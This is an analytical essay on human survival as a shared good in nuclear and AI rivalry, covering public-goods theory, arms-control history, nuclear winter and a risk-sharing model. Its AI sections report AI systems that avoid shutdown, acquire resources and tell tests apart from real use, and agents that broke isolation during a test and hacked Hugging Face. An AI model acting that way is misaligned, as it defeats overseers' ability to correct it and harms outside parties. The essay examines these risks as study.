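# Human survival as a shared global good in competition over nuclear weapons and AI

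## What it means to call human survival a shared good

States compete for military and technological advantage, and some of the technologies they compete over could kill everyone, including the winner's own people. Nuclear weapons raised this problem in the 1950s. Many AI researchers believe that advanced AI now raises it too, because someone might use AI systems for mass harm, or because people might lose control of the systems, meaning that the systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Since 1955, physicists, philosophers, politicians and, more recently, computer scientists have made much the same argument, that human survival is a good all states share and that each state must protect it even while competing with the others.

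People have used the term "shared good" to mean at least three different things, and what a state would have to do differs a good deal among them. The idea therefore needs analysis, even though hardly anyone opposes human survival.

The outcome to avoid is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt over some centuries. The second half of the definition can cover totalitarianism, which Bostrom lists among the important risks alongside superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field). A government convinced that its rival would impose a permanent worldwide tyranny can therefore cite humanity's future as a reason to compete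 harder.

### Types of good, and two ways rivalry goes wrong

Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the resulting four categories to international affairs. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, because its owners can exclude others and each barrel can be burnt only once. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can cut off non-members but an additional user doesn't reduce the service for existing ones. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, because no one can keep fleets out and each fleet's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. A stable climate is a public good, because it reaches every country and no country's enjoyment of it reduces anyone else's. Economists call a public good global when its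 benefit covers the planet, and the paper gives a low risk of world-scale war as another example.

Markets and governments tend to supply too little of such goods because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to others that an actor does not take into account. A company that spends money on making its AI systems safer pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has reason to wait for someone else to pay. A state that gambles with everyone's safety keeps any gains for itself while others share the risk.

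Rivalry adds two further problems. One is a race, in which each side speeds up, and may cut safety, for fear that the other will get there first. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), a public warning about nuclear war by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine scientists, describes such a race. It argues that even if East and West had promised in peacetime not to use hydrogen bombs, both would start building them once war broke out, because a side that built the bombs would defeat a side that did not.

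In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a government that wants only to be left alone builds missiles to discourage an attack. Its neighbour can count the missiles but cannot verify why they were built, so it builds more of its own. This can happen even if both governments sincerely want peace and there is no prize for being first.

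### Survival, the margin of safety, and safety knowledge

Human survival is a pure public good. If humanity survives, every state benefits, and no blockade or sanction could withhold that benefit from one bloc while delivering it to another. One country's benefit also does not reduce another's. This is much less true of avoiding smaller disasters. A catastrophe from which the world could recover would hit some countries harder than others, and a government might persuade itself that its own country would survive. How reasonable that belief is depends on physical facts about nuclear war and technical facts about AI.

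States' decisions affect survival only indirectly, however, by changing the margin of safety, or how far the world is from catastrophe. Jonathan Schell uses the phrase in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war that became a key text of the disarmament movement. He imagines a world council that orders the destruction of all nuclear weapons. Nations could rebuild them within months, so the council orders the destruction of the factories, and then of the factories that make the factories. Each step adds only a little to the margin, because people would still know the physics.

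Schell also proposes a clock that would show how much time the people of the earth can be sure they have left. With missiles ready to fire, it stands at midnight or a fraction of a second before. If a treaty moved all warheads into storage, the clock would show the time needed to put them back on their launchers, and if states destroyed the weapons, it would show the time needed to manufacture new ones. Most later writers measure the margin by the probability of catastrophe, which can be low even when Schell's clock stands at midnight. For example, a defender of deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation) would say that the yearly chance of war between two rivals with missiles on constant alert is very low.

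On either measure, the margin behaves like a commons. Suppose, for illustration, that governments agreed the world should bear no more than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in a century. If one state's arsenal and alert practices already account for 0.7 percentage points, all the others have 0.3 between them, and any one of them can take all of it without permission. A state can enjoy safety without leaving less for others, but the risks it takes use up the margin they share. The same distinction applies to climate. Blomquist and colleagues class a stable climate as a public good, but they also quote a complaint that the nations of the Global North have consumed more than three times their share of the atmosphere. Those nations consumed the atmosphere's limited room for emissions, which is a commons because one nation's use leaves less for the rest.

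States that reduce the margin of safety are in a worse position than a fleet that overfishes. The fleet sees its catch shrink and has some chance to change course, while the states may see no warning before a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that learning from failure is no use when the first failure is final. The risk is also hard to measure reliably. Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent total existential risk for this century fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, but added that they rest heavily on subjective judgment.

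Safety knowledge, such as how to stop a warhead from going off by accident or how to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour, isn't used up when one country applies it. But a government can classify it and a company can patent it or keep it secret, so it starts out as a club good and becomes a public good when someone publishes it. Blomquist and colleagues expect most AI safety knowledge to spread eventually because the field tends to publish openly. They also recognise that a state might withhold it, both to keep an advantage and because some safety methods make systems more capable. The staff, money and computers that produce the knowledge are private goods.

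| | Can a state shut others out? | Does one state's use leave less for the rest? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | No | No | Public good |
| Margin of safety | No | Yes, every risky act narrows it for all | Commons |
| Safety knowledge | Yes, through secrecy or patents | No | Club good until someone publishes it |

The practical consequences depend on how each good is produced. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need everyone's contributions added together, goods that depend on the weakest link, and goods that need a single best shot. Safety knowledge is often a best-shot good, because one laboratory's breakthrough would benefit the whole world if the laboratory released it. The margin of safety depends both on the sum of what states do and on the weakest link, the most reckless state. Unsafe AI development in any one place could endanger people everywhere,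 even if the state responsible had published everything it knew about safety.

### The idea from 1955 to 2024

Russell had tried out the Manifesto's argument in a BBC talk, "Man's Peril", on 23 December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In the Manifesto, released on 9 July 1955, the signatories addressed scientists and the general public, and through them governments. They reported that the best authorities thought a war with hydrogen bombs might quite possibly put an end to the human race, chiefly through radioactive dust. They added that the experts called this outcome possible, but that none called it certain.

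The Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that no steps could any longer give either side military victory, and it urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes. It held that banning nuclear weapons would help by reducing the fear of surprise attack, but only as a first step. The full remedy was to give up war, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Two signatories added reservations. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie specified that all states would have to agree to the limitations, and the geneticist Hermann Muller that any reduction of arms should be balanced and cover all armaments.

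Most of the signatories admitted that they were not neutral between Communism and anti-Communism, and they did not ask anyone else to stop taking sides. They wanted the contest settled by some means other than war, which leaves a great deal of room for competition. Their appeal also led to the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits the conferences with vital background work for later arms treaties.

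Schell wrote for ordinary readers at a time when he thought the United States and the Soviet Union had enough weapons that they might be able to destroy the species. Because the danger comes from knowledge of physics, which any nation can acquire, he concluded that "it is all of mankind that threatens all of mankind". He still held the two superpowers chiefly responsible. He thought only a global political settlement could last, but he did not oppose arms talks in the meantime, comparing them to aspirin for a patient who needs surgery. According to Wikipedia's *The Fate of the Earth*, the book's final essay presents the choice as one between survival and national sovereignty.

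Schell argued that extinction involves two separate losses, the deaths of the living and the loss of all future generations. He illustrated the second by imagining a substance that sterilised everyone but did them no other harm. Nobody would die any sooner, yet the species would die out. He called the stake infinite for practical purposes and argued that, since a fraction of infinity is still infinity, people have no right to risk extinction even when the chance is small.

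That last step has implausible consequences. If every fraction of an infinite loss is equally infinite, a one-in-ten chance of extinction is no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance, and a government has no reason to prefer the policy that lowers the odds. Schell's own clock, which gives different readings for different degrees of disarmament, makes sense only if the size of the danger matters. The objection doesn't undermine his distinction between the two losses, which later work kept.

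The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, applied the idea to diplomacy in its report *Common Security*, adopted on 25 April 1982. According to SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), the report's central argument is that no country can make itself secure in the long run through decisions about its own forces alone, because its security also depends on how potential adversaries act and react. The commission turned this security dilemma into advice for governments. It recognised every nation's legitimate right to security, called for restraint, and rejected military force as a way to settle disputes between states. The International Peace Bureau's account, also titled *Common Security*, describes the report as a reply to Ronald Reagan's pursuit of military superiority.

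The commission wanted international security to rest on "a commitment to joint survival" instead of the threat of mutual destruction (quoted in ITUC, *Common Security 2022*, 2022). Supporters of nuclear deterrence would dispute the contrast, since they think the threat of mutual destruction has kept both sides alive. The commission's argument is narrower than Schell's because it starts from what two adversaries need from each other. A government can therefore accept it for selfish reasons, without holding any view about humanity as a whole.

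Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk is a global public good. The usual theory predicts that the world will get too little of it, because even a large country that makes the world safer captures only a small part of the value. A country with a twentieth of the world's people gets roughly a twentieth of the benefit that goes to the living. Bostrom expected that even a world government, which would capture all of that benefit, would do too little, because most of the people who gain have not been born. They would gladly pay the present generation to be more careful, but they have no way to do it.

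Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind. The argument is less straightforward for states. A country that receives only a twentieth of the value of human survival may still have a strong incentive to protect it, because that share includes the lives of all its citizens, which is about as much as a government can lose. Bostrom also noted that the need for cooperation varies with the danger. Any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet alone, whereas avoiding an arms race may require every state to join, since a single defector could undo the others' efforts.

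In *Existential Security* (2020), Nathan Sears took the idea into security studies, where scholars start by asking what a policy should protect. National security protects the state, and human security, a framework that gained ground after the Cold War, protects the individual. Sears proposed existential security to protect humankind. He meant it to address human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction, a wider range than Bostrom's, and he warned that treating them as national security matters could make them worse. In a further article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he described humanity as interdependent for its survival and argued that war, military force and the balance of power no longer protect anyone against weapons and technologies on this scale. He later studied why great powers fail to act.

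Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a serious objection to Sears's proposal by asking who gets to speak for "humanity". In the tradition Sears drew on, security means naming a threat to something precious and so justifying exceptional measures. If this is done for the whole planet, they argue, powerful states may pursue their own interests in humanity's name, with emergency powers that nobody can easily refuse. The objection is stronger against a framework that authorises someone to act on everyone's behalf than against a demand that powerful states hold back, though someone still has to judge how much restraint is enough. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (2025), brings the concept closer to Palme's by suggesting a "common security" arrangement among the great powers.

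Chinese and Western scientists made a similar appeal about AI in September 2024, when they met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants in the dialogues include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the meetings as successors to the Manifesto and Pugwash. The scientists' *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) mainly asks states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to show that a powerful system is safe before deploying it, and fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and other states claim. Gardels's version of the statement sets a funding target of a third of AI research and development, while the archived version has only "a significant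 fraction".

The Venice scientists accepted rivalry more openly than any of their predecessors. They called on states to treat AI safety as a cooperative area of technical work, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. In the longer term, they also wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. States could cooperate on safety without slowing their competition over capabilities, but such a regime would limit that competition.

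### Disagreement over which thing is the good

Blomquist and colleagues compared the Venice statement with three other 2024 documents that apply the language of public goods to AI, and found a different good in each. On their reading, the Venice scientists meant safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy experts, treats scientific understanding of AI as the good. A Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai emphasizes the capacity to govern AI. The United Nations' advisory body on AI included several goods, among them knowledge, standards and the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI. A December 2024 workshop on the paper produced three more candidates, including human agency.

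The general finding holds up, although one can dispute the reading of Venice. The scientists there justified the phrase by the global reach of the risks, which fits the margin of safety better than it fits any protocol. The paper's table of possible framings has seven rows, and human survival is not the core good in any of them. Most of the rows name means to survival, such as knowledge, institutions and equipment, and a state can withhold many of those. Blomquist and colleagues recognise this gap when they separate the core good from the tools for supplying it, which may be excludable or rivalrous even where the good is neither.

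This confusion matters because diplomats who agree that AI safety is a global public good may have agreed to publish research, to fund computing centres in poorer countries, or to slow AI development. A government can do the first two without reducing the danger it imposes on everyone else. The Chinese report and the UN body also had other legitimate aims, above all fairness to developing countries, and those aims do not depend on any claim about survival.

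### The claim under examination

All states, including rivals, owe one another restraint in actions that reduce the world's margin of safety, and a fair share of the work of restoring it. They may still compete for wealth, influence and even military strength, as long as the way they compete does not raise the risk of existential catastrophe above what all of them could reasonably accept.

This is less demanding than Schell's position, since it leaves sovereign states in place, and less demanding than the 1955 signatories' call for an end to war. It is more demanding than a separate zone for joint research. It does not by itself create a duty to share safety knowledge with a rival, although sharing may turn out to be one of the easier ways to restore the margin. The proviso is hard to apply because nearly every serious move in a military or technological contest adds some risk. A state therefore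 needs to know how much is too much, and none of the documents from 1955 to 2024 gives a figure.

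## How a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI would harm the state that caused it

The claim that rivals share an interest in survival depends on a physical premise, that no state can confine the worst harm from a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI to its enemy. If a government could burn its enemy's cities and still feed its own people, or build an AI system that endangered only its rival, a reckless policy would be cruel but might still benefit it.

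There is fairly good evidence that a large nuclear attack on cities would badly hurt the attacker, but much weaker evidence that any nuclear war would kill everyone. For AI, both conclusions depend on forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet.

### From burning cities to famine

The scientists who signed the Manifesto in 1955 mainly feared radioactive dust. Researchers now expect that, away from the fighting, hunger would kill far more people than the dust. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford research centre's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, says that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, roughly ten times as many as fallout. It says that environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill roughly ten times as many as the explosions.

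According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, a nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can set fire to things kilometres away, and a blast wave that wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If a city contains enough fuel, these fires may merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

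Most of the climate effects depend on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling clear it from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, which lies above the weather and has little vertical mixing. Sunlight heats the dark particles and lifts them higher, while winds spread them around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly, rainfall patterns change within about two weeks, and growing seasons shorten.

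In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. Five of the amounts come from hypothetical wars between India and Pakistan. The largest comes from a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, in which weapons also hit China.

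| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

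A 15-kiloton weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Even the smallest of these wars would cut the world's crop calories by 7 per cent over the first five years, more than any drop since international records began in 1961. In the largest war, farmland would cool by almost 15°C at the worst point and crop production would fall by around 90 per cent. Fishing couldn't make up the difference, since wild marine fish supply only about 0.5 per cent of the calories people eat.

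The famine figures depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that stored food would run out in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that farmers would divert half of their animal feed to people. Each country would then give a survival ration to as many people as it could and nothing to the rest. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none and gave all their feed crops to people, there would be enough for everyone in the 47-million-tonne case. That is unlikely, given that more than 700 million people went undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food. But much of the famine in the smaller wars would come from how governments responded. In the largest war, there would not be enough food for everyone even if countries shared it.

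The study also leaves out factors that would reduce the harm, such as hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, and factors that would increase it, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light. It is hard to tell whether the study overstates or understates the harm overall.

### Self-assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction requires the victim to retaliate. In the 1980s the astrophysicist Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter, argued that an attacker might not survive even if the victim never retaliated. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Sagan reasoned that the United States could win a nuclear war with little damage at home and still face ruin, because smoke from its enemies' cities would block sunlight from its own fields. Robock and Toon (2012), in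 *Self-assured destruction*, applied the argument to the smaller arsenals planned under New START, a US-Russian arms treaty, and concluded that an attack by either side could still be suicidal.

Xia and colleagues' national figures give a rough estimate of how a one-sided nuclear attack would harm the attacker. The climate responds to the amount of soot in the stratosphere, wherever it came from, so an attack that put up 47 million tonnes would have about the same effect as a war that did. With that much soot, the food available in the second year would fall by 79 per cent in the United States, 82 per cent in China and 89 per cent in Russia. These figures leave out any damage from enemy weapons.

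India and Pakistan would suffer less from the smoke than countries farther north, because they lie closer to the equator and have more warmth to lose before crops fail. In the scenario where a war between them produces 37 million tonnes of smoke, India's food supply falls by about 5 per cent and Pakistan's by 12 per cent. The United States, which has no part in the fighting, loses 60 per cent, China 75 per cent and Russia 88 per cent. Most of the climate harm from an unanswered Indian or Pakistani attack would therefore fall on countries that had no say in it. Those countries have a direct interest in preventing the war, but the smoke would do much less to deter India and Pakistan.

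Self-assured destruction applies to attacks that burn cities. An attacker that aimed only at missile silos in open country would produce much less soot, but it could not be sure that the war would stop there.

### The dispute over the soot

The most serious challenge to these results came in 2018 from Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. They modeled the same exchange of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs between India and Pakistan. When they assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere, they got cooling similar to earlier estimates. But when they simulated the fires themselves, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, and no nuclear winter followed.

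Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the simulated fire burned a thinly built American suburb, which holds much less fuel than a crowded South Asian city and so would not produce a firestorm. Xia and colleagues later pointed to forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere, warmed in the sunlight, climbed further and lasted for months. These fires are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for how much soot a war would put there, because they delivered at most about 20,000 tonnes, 250 times less than the smallest war in the study.

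The two camps mostly agree about what the soot would do if it got high enough, but disagree about how much would get there. Ross notes that university and civilian scientists usually find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually stress the uncertainties. He sides with the universities and argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. That may explain why some institutions would welcome a particular result, but it can't show which fire model is right. Better measurements of what is in cities and how it burns could show which model is right.

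A National Academies committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step, with the greatest gaps in knowledge about how cities burn and how people would behave afterwards. It ran no models of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It recommended that modelling groups run the same cases and compare results, as climate scientists already do.

The committee also proposed smaller wars for future study, with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The largest would involve 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the scenario that produced the 5.3 billion figure. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Under those assumptions, a war would probably produce less soot than the worst case above, but modellers dispute how much less.

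A United Nations panel may do better. The General Assembly set it up in December 2024, and its 21 scientists must report in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The last comparable UN study dates from 1988. The panel first met in September 2025 and consulted governments and outside experts in April 2026. In November 2026, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's assessment as still under way.

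The members of the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war have quite different starting points. One deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. He hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Another member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. If the panel can agree on a range for how much soot a nuclear war would produce, that range will deserve more trust than either camp's current figures.

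A government can draw a conclusion before 2027. If its advisers give the university models only a one-in-five chance of being right, a large attack on cities would carry a one-in-five chance of destroying most of the country's own food supply, even if no one fired back.

The harm can also spread by means other than soot. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that countries have built their food, energy, trade and financial systems for efficiency, with little spare capacity. Even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and cut off water and power far from any explosion. This would hold even if Reisner and colleagues are right about the smoke.

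### How far famine is from extinction

In Xia and colleagues' worst case, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries they studied in 2010 would have no food. Most countries could keep fewer than a quarter of their people alive, but Australia could still feed itself, because it relies on wheat and its wheat harvests would stay about the same or even increase. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

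Lewis-Jones, in *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, argues that any all-out war between great powers threatens "species annihilation", although he accepts that nobody can know. Scientists who model nuclear war are usually more careful. Robock told diplomats in April 2026 that starvation could kill most of humanity, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, treats nuclear winter as the most credible route to a global nuclear catastrophe but judges a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

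The best case for taking extinction seriously is in Toon's lecture announcement. According to the announcement, an asteroid impact 66 million years ago caused a physically similar but more extreme shock, and about 75 per cent of known species died out. Humans, however, can store food, move seeds and grow food that needs little light. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines what balanced diets people could get from such foods after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. The study has to rely on models because no nuclear winter has occurred, and producing those foods in time would be very difficult. Still, the species would continue if even a small fraction of the world's people succeeded.

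A war could also be an existential catastrophe if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, but none of the studies above models that. Permanent collapse seems less likely than a few terrible centuries, because survivors would have libraries, scrap metal, seeds and plenty of time. This is a guess about human societies that climate models can't test.

The distinction between catastrophe and extinction affects which arguments for restraint hold up. A government that cares only about its own citizens has reason for restraint even without a risk of extinction, because losing four-fifths of the country's food is already about as bad as anything it can imagine. Schell's argument about the loss of all future generations depends on extinction or something equally permanent, which remains a small and poorly understood possibility for nuclear war.

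### How an uncontrolled AI could threaten its maker

Developers train an advanced AI system on huge amounts of data and reward results they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system may learn to pursue something that scored well in training but differs from what they wanted. Engineers can fix this in a weak system by retraining it, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligent one. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers, money and access, and harder to achieve after a shutdown. A system that was good enough at planning could therefore work to gain resources and avoid correction, even if it had no hatred of people. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* similarly describes the long-term fear as a conflict with humans over essential resources.

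None of these steps depends on which country built the system. Its developer would probably face the danger first, because the system would start out in the developer's data centres with access to its networks. Rivals would face it soon after, because they use the same internet and much of the same software. Senator Ted Cruz told reporters in September 2026 that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather have American ones than Chinese ones. That preference makes sense if the danger is that the other side will use AI as a weapon, but not if the danger is loss of control, because a system that ignores American instructions gives the United States no advantage.

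The argument has several weak points. Companies might fail to build superintelligence, or might find ways to give it the right goals. People might notice trouble early and stop it. Even a system that escaped might be unable to threaten human survival. A weaker system could get out of control and hurt only one company or country before engineers shut it down. Harm to every country is unavoidable only if the system is too capable for anyone to contain.

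Deliberate misuse of AI could also cause shared harm. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health judged that nuclear war and AI-enabled biological weapons could each threaten humanity's survival, though both were unlikely, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026). A contagious pathogen would cross borders, as smoke does, and could spread back to the country that released it. This risk of misuse is not evidence about whether people can keep control of AI.

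### The evidence by late 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts reviewed the research. They judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This is a problem for everyone who relies on safety tests, because a system that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently outside tests. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

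In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

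The incident supports parts of the argument. Capable agents did something their developer had not authorised, the developer's barriers failed, and it was slow to find out. The victim was a company in the developer's own country, which is roughly what one would expect if nearby systems are the most exposed. But the testers had set the agents to hacking, and people regained control. The incident falls far short of showing a system that can permanently defeat every attempt to stop it. Given this evidence, a reasonable person could worry about how well companies contain their systems and still doubt that extinction is likely.

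The two leading governments describe the danger of AI differently. President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, while President Trump called such warnings a "sick conspiracy" in September, according to CBS News. These statements add no technical evidence, but they show that politicians still openly dispute whether an uncontrolled AI would physically harm the state that caused it, a premise American and Soviet leaders came to accept for nuclear war.

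### What expert probabilities measure

Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction or superintelligence from past cases, as airlines can for crashes, because neither has ever happened. An expert who gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore reporting a degree of belief, as Bostrom acknowledged of the estimates he cited.

AI researchers' estimates of the risk from AI seem to depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of these researchers in 2023. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. A different group was asked about the same outcome arising specifically from an inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The answers are inconsistent, because the narrower event is only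 one way for the broader one to happen.

Caution is also warranted because people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to study the danger, and people who think it is harmless may be more likely to build it. Knowing how to train an AI model doesn't make someone an expert on how governments and armies would respond to an emergency. The 15 per cent risk of disaster used in one well-known model of an AI race is an assumption that the model does not test.

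These estimates still have some value. Governments have to act on judgements of this kind whenever something has never happened before, and any estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war is also such a judgement. The surveys are good evidence that many informed people do not consider the danger negligible, but they do not establish whether the right number is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

### Comparing the two dangers

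A state can store nuclear warheads for decades without harming anyone outside its borders. Accidents and false alarms make possession risky, but the famine comes only if somebody detonates the weapons over cities. AI may cause harm before anyone decides to use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a more capable system could escape during training. Restraint may therefore have to begin with the decision to build a dangerous AI system, because a promise not to use it against a rival would leave much of the danger in place.

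Uncertainty about nuclear war also differs in kind from uncertainty about AI. Physicists know what a nuclear explosion does, and both sides in the soot dispute accept that enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about the amount of soot, and better fire experiments could narrow that disagreement. AI experts disagree about whether the central mechanism of harm would operate at all. A leader could therefore speed up AI development in the sincere belief that there is nothing to fear, but could hardly claim to think a nuclear attack on a hundred cities harmless. However, the worst AI outcome would be worse than the worst nuclear outcome in the studies above, because a famine would ease as the sky cleared, while a superintelligence that people couldn't stop might leave no safe place and no chance of recovery.

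Governments own nuclear weapons and decide when to use them, so it is usually clear which state would be responsible for a war. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, for customers as well as for national advantage. A government might not know what a company is training or how well the company has contained it. A state could therefore cause a catastrophe without having made a decision, because it left the decision to a firm that would bear only a tiny part of the losses.

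## Why states acting separately take too much shared risk

Self-interest makes governments careful up to a point, because a state that caused a global catastrophe would lose everything it has. But a government that counts only its own country's losses will accept far more risk than all governments would accept if they decided together. This is true even if no state fears another and none gains by being first.

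### The arithmetic of a shared risk

Suppose a state values its own survival at V, in whatever units it likes. It can take a step that brings it a gain of g but has a probability p of destroying everyone. The step might be releasing a powerful AI system before its developers have finished testing it, or relying on a cheap missile-warning system that sometimes gives false alarms. If the state does nothing, it keeps V. If it takes the step, it has V + g with probability 1 − p, and nothing with probability p. On average, the step is worth taking if

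(1 − p)(V + g) > V, which simplifies to p < g/(V + g).

This is the state's private limit on risk. Now suppose that N equal states decide together whether one of them may take the step. They have N times V to lose, but the gain is still only g, so the step is worthwhile for the group only if

p < g/(NV + g).

When g is small compared with V, this shared limit is roughly the private limit divided by N.

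With ten states, V = 100, g = 1.5 and p = 1 per cent, the private limit is about 1.48 per cent and the shared limit about 0.15 per cent. The risk is below the private limit but above the shared one, so each state goes ahead, although the ten together would forbid it. A state that takes the step alone raises its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) from 100 to about 100.5. Each of the other nine drops from 100 to 99, a combined loss of nine units.

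If all ten states take the step and the risks are independent, the chance that everyone survives is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4 per cent. Each state's expected value is then 90.4 per cent of 101.5, or about 91.8, which is lower than if no state had taken the step.

It might seem that a state should hold back once it sees where this is heading. But holding back does not help it, as its expected values show:

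| | The other nine hold back | The other nine go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 100 | 91.4 |
| This state goes ahead | 100.5 | 91.8 |

The other states' risks reduce the value of both options by the same proportion, so they don't affect which option is better. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer joint restraint. Reminding a government that it would be destroyed too won't change its choice, because it has already counted its own destruction in full but left out the losses of the other nine states.

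The problem arises only for risks between the two limits. If p were 3 per cent, each state would refuse on its own, and if p were 0.1 per cent, the ten could reasonably let one another go ahead. The dangerous steps look small enough for a sensible minister to approve. Ten of them at 1 per cent each would create nearly ten times the risk allowed by the earlier illustrative limit of 1 per cent a century for the whole world. If every state took one such step each decade, the chance of getting through the century would be about 37 per cent.

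The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If only two of the ten states can take the step, they might agree on a limit that suits them both but still imposes too much risk on the rest. For example, if both go ahead at p = 0.7 per cent, each ends up slightly better off, at about 100.1, while the other eight states each fall to 98.6.

The gap also depends on who gets the benefit. If one state's step brought g to each of the ten states, as a cure for cancer might, the group would accept the same amount of risk as a single state. AI could bring both shared gains, such as medical discoveries, which tend to spread, and gains that stay with one state, such as a commercial or military lead.

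Mistakes about p increase the danger. Suppose the true risk is 2 per cent, which every well-informed state would refuse, but each of the ten states has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging the step safe enough. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 65 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe this problem for AI as a kind of winner's curse in which, other things equal, whoever most underestimates the danger of deploying a system is most likely to deploy it.

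### Restraint and research need different kinds of effort

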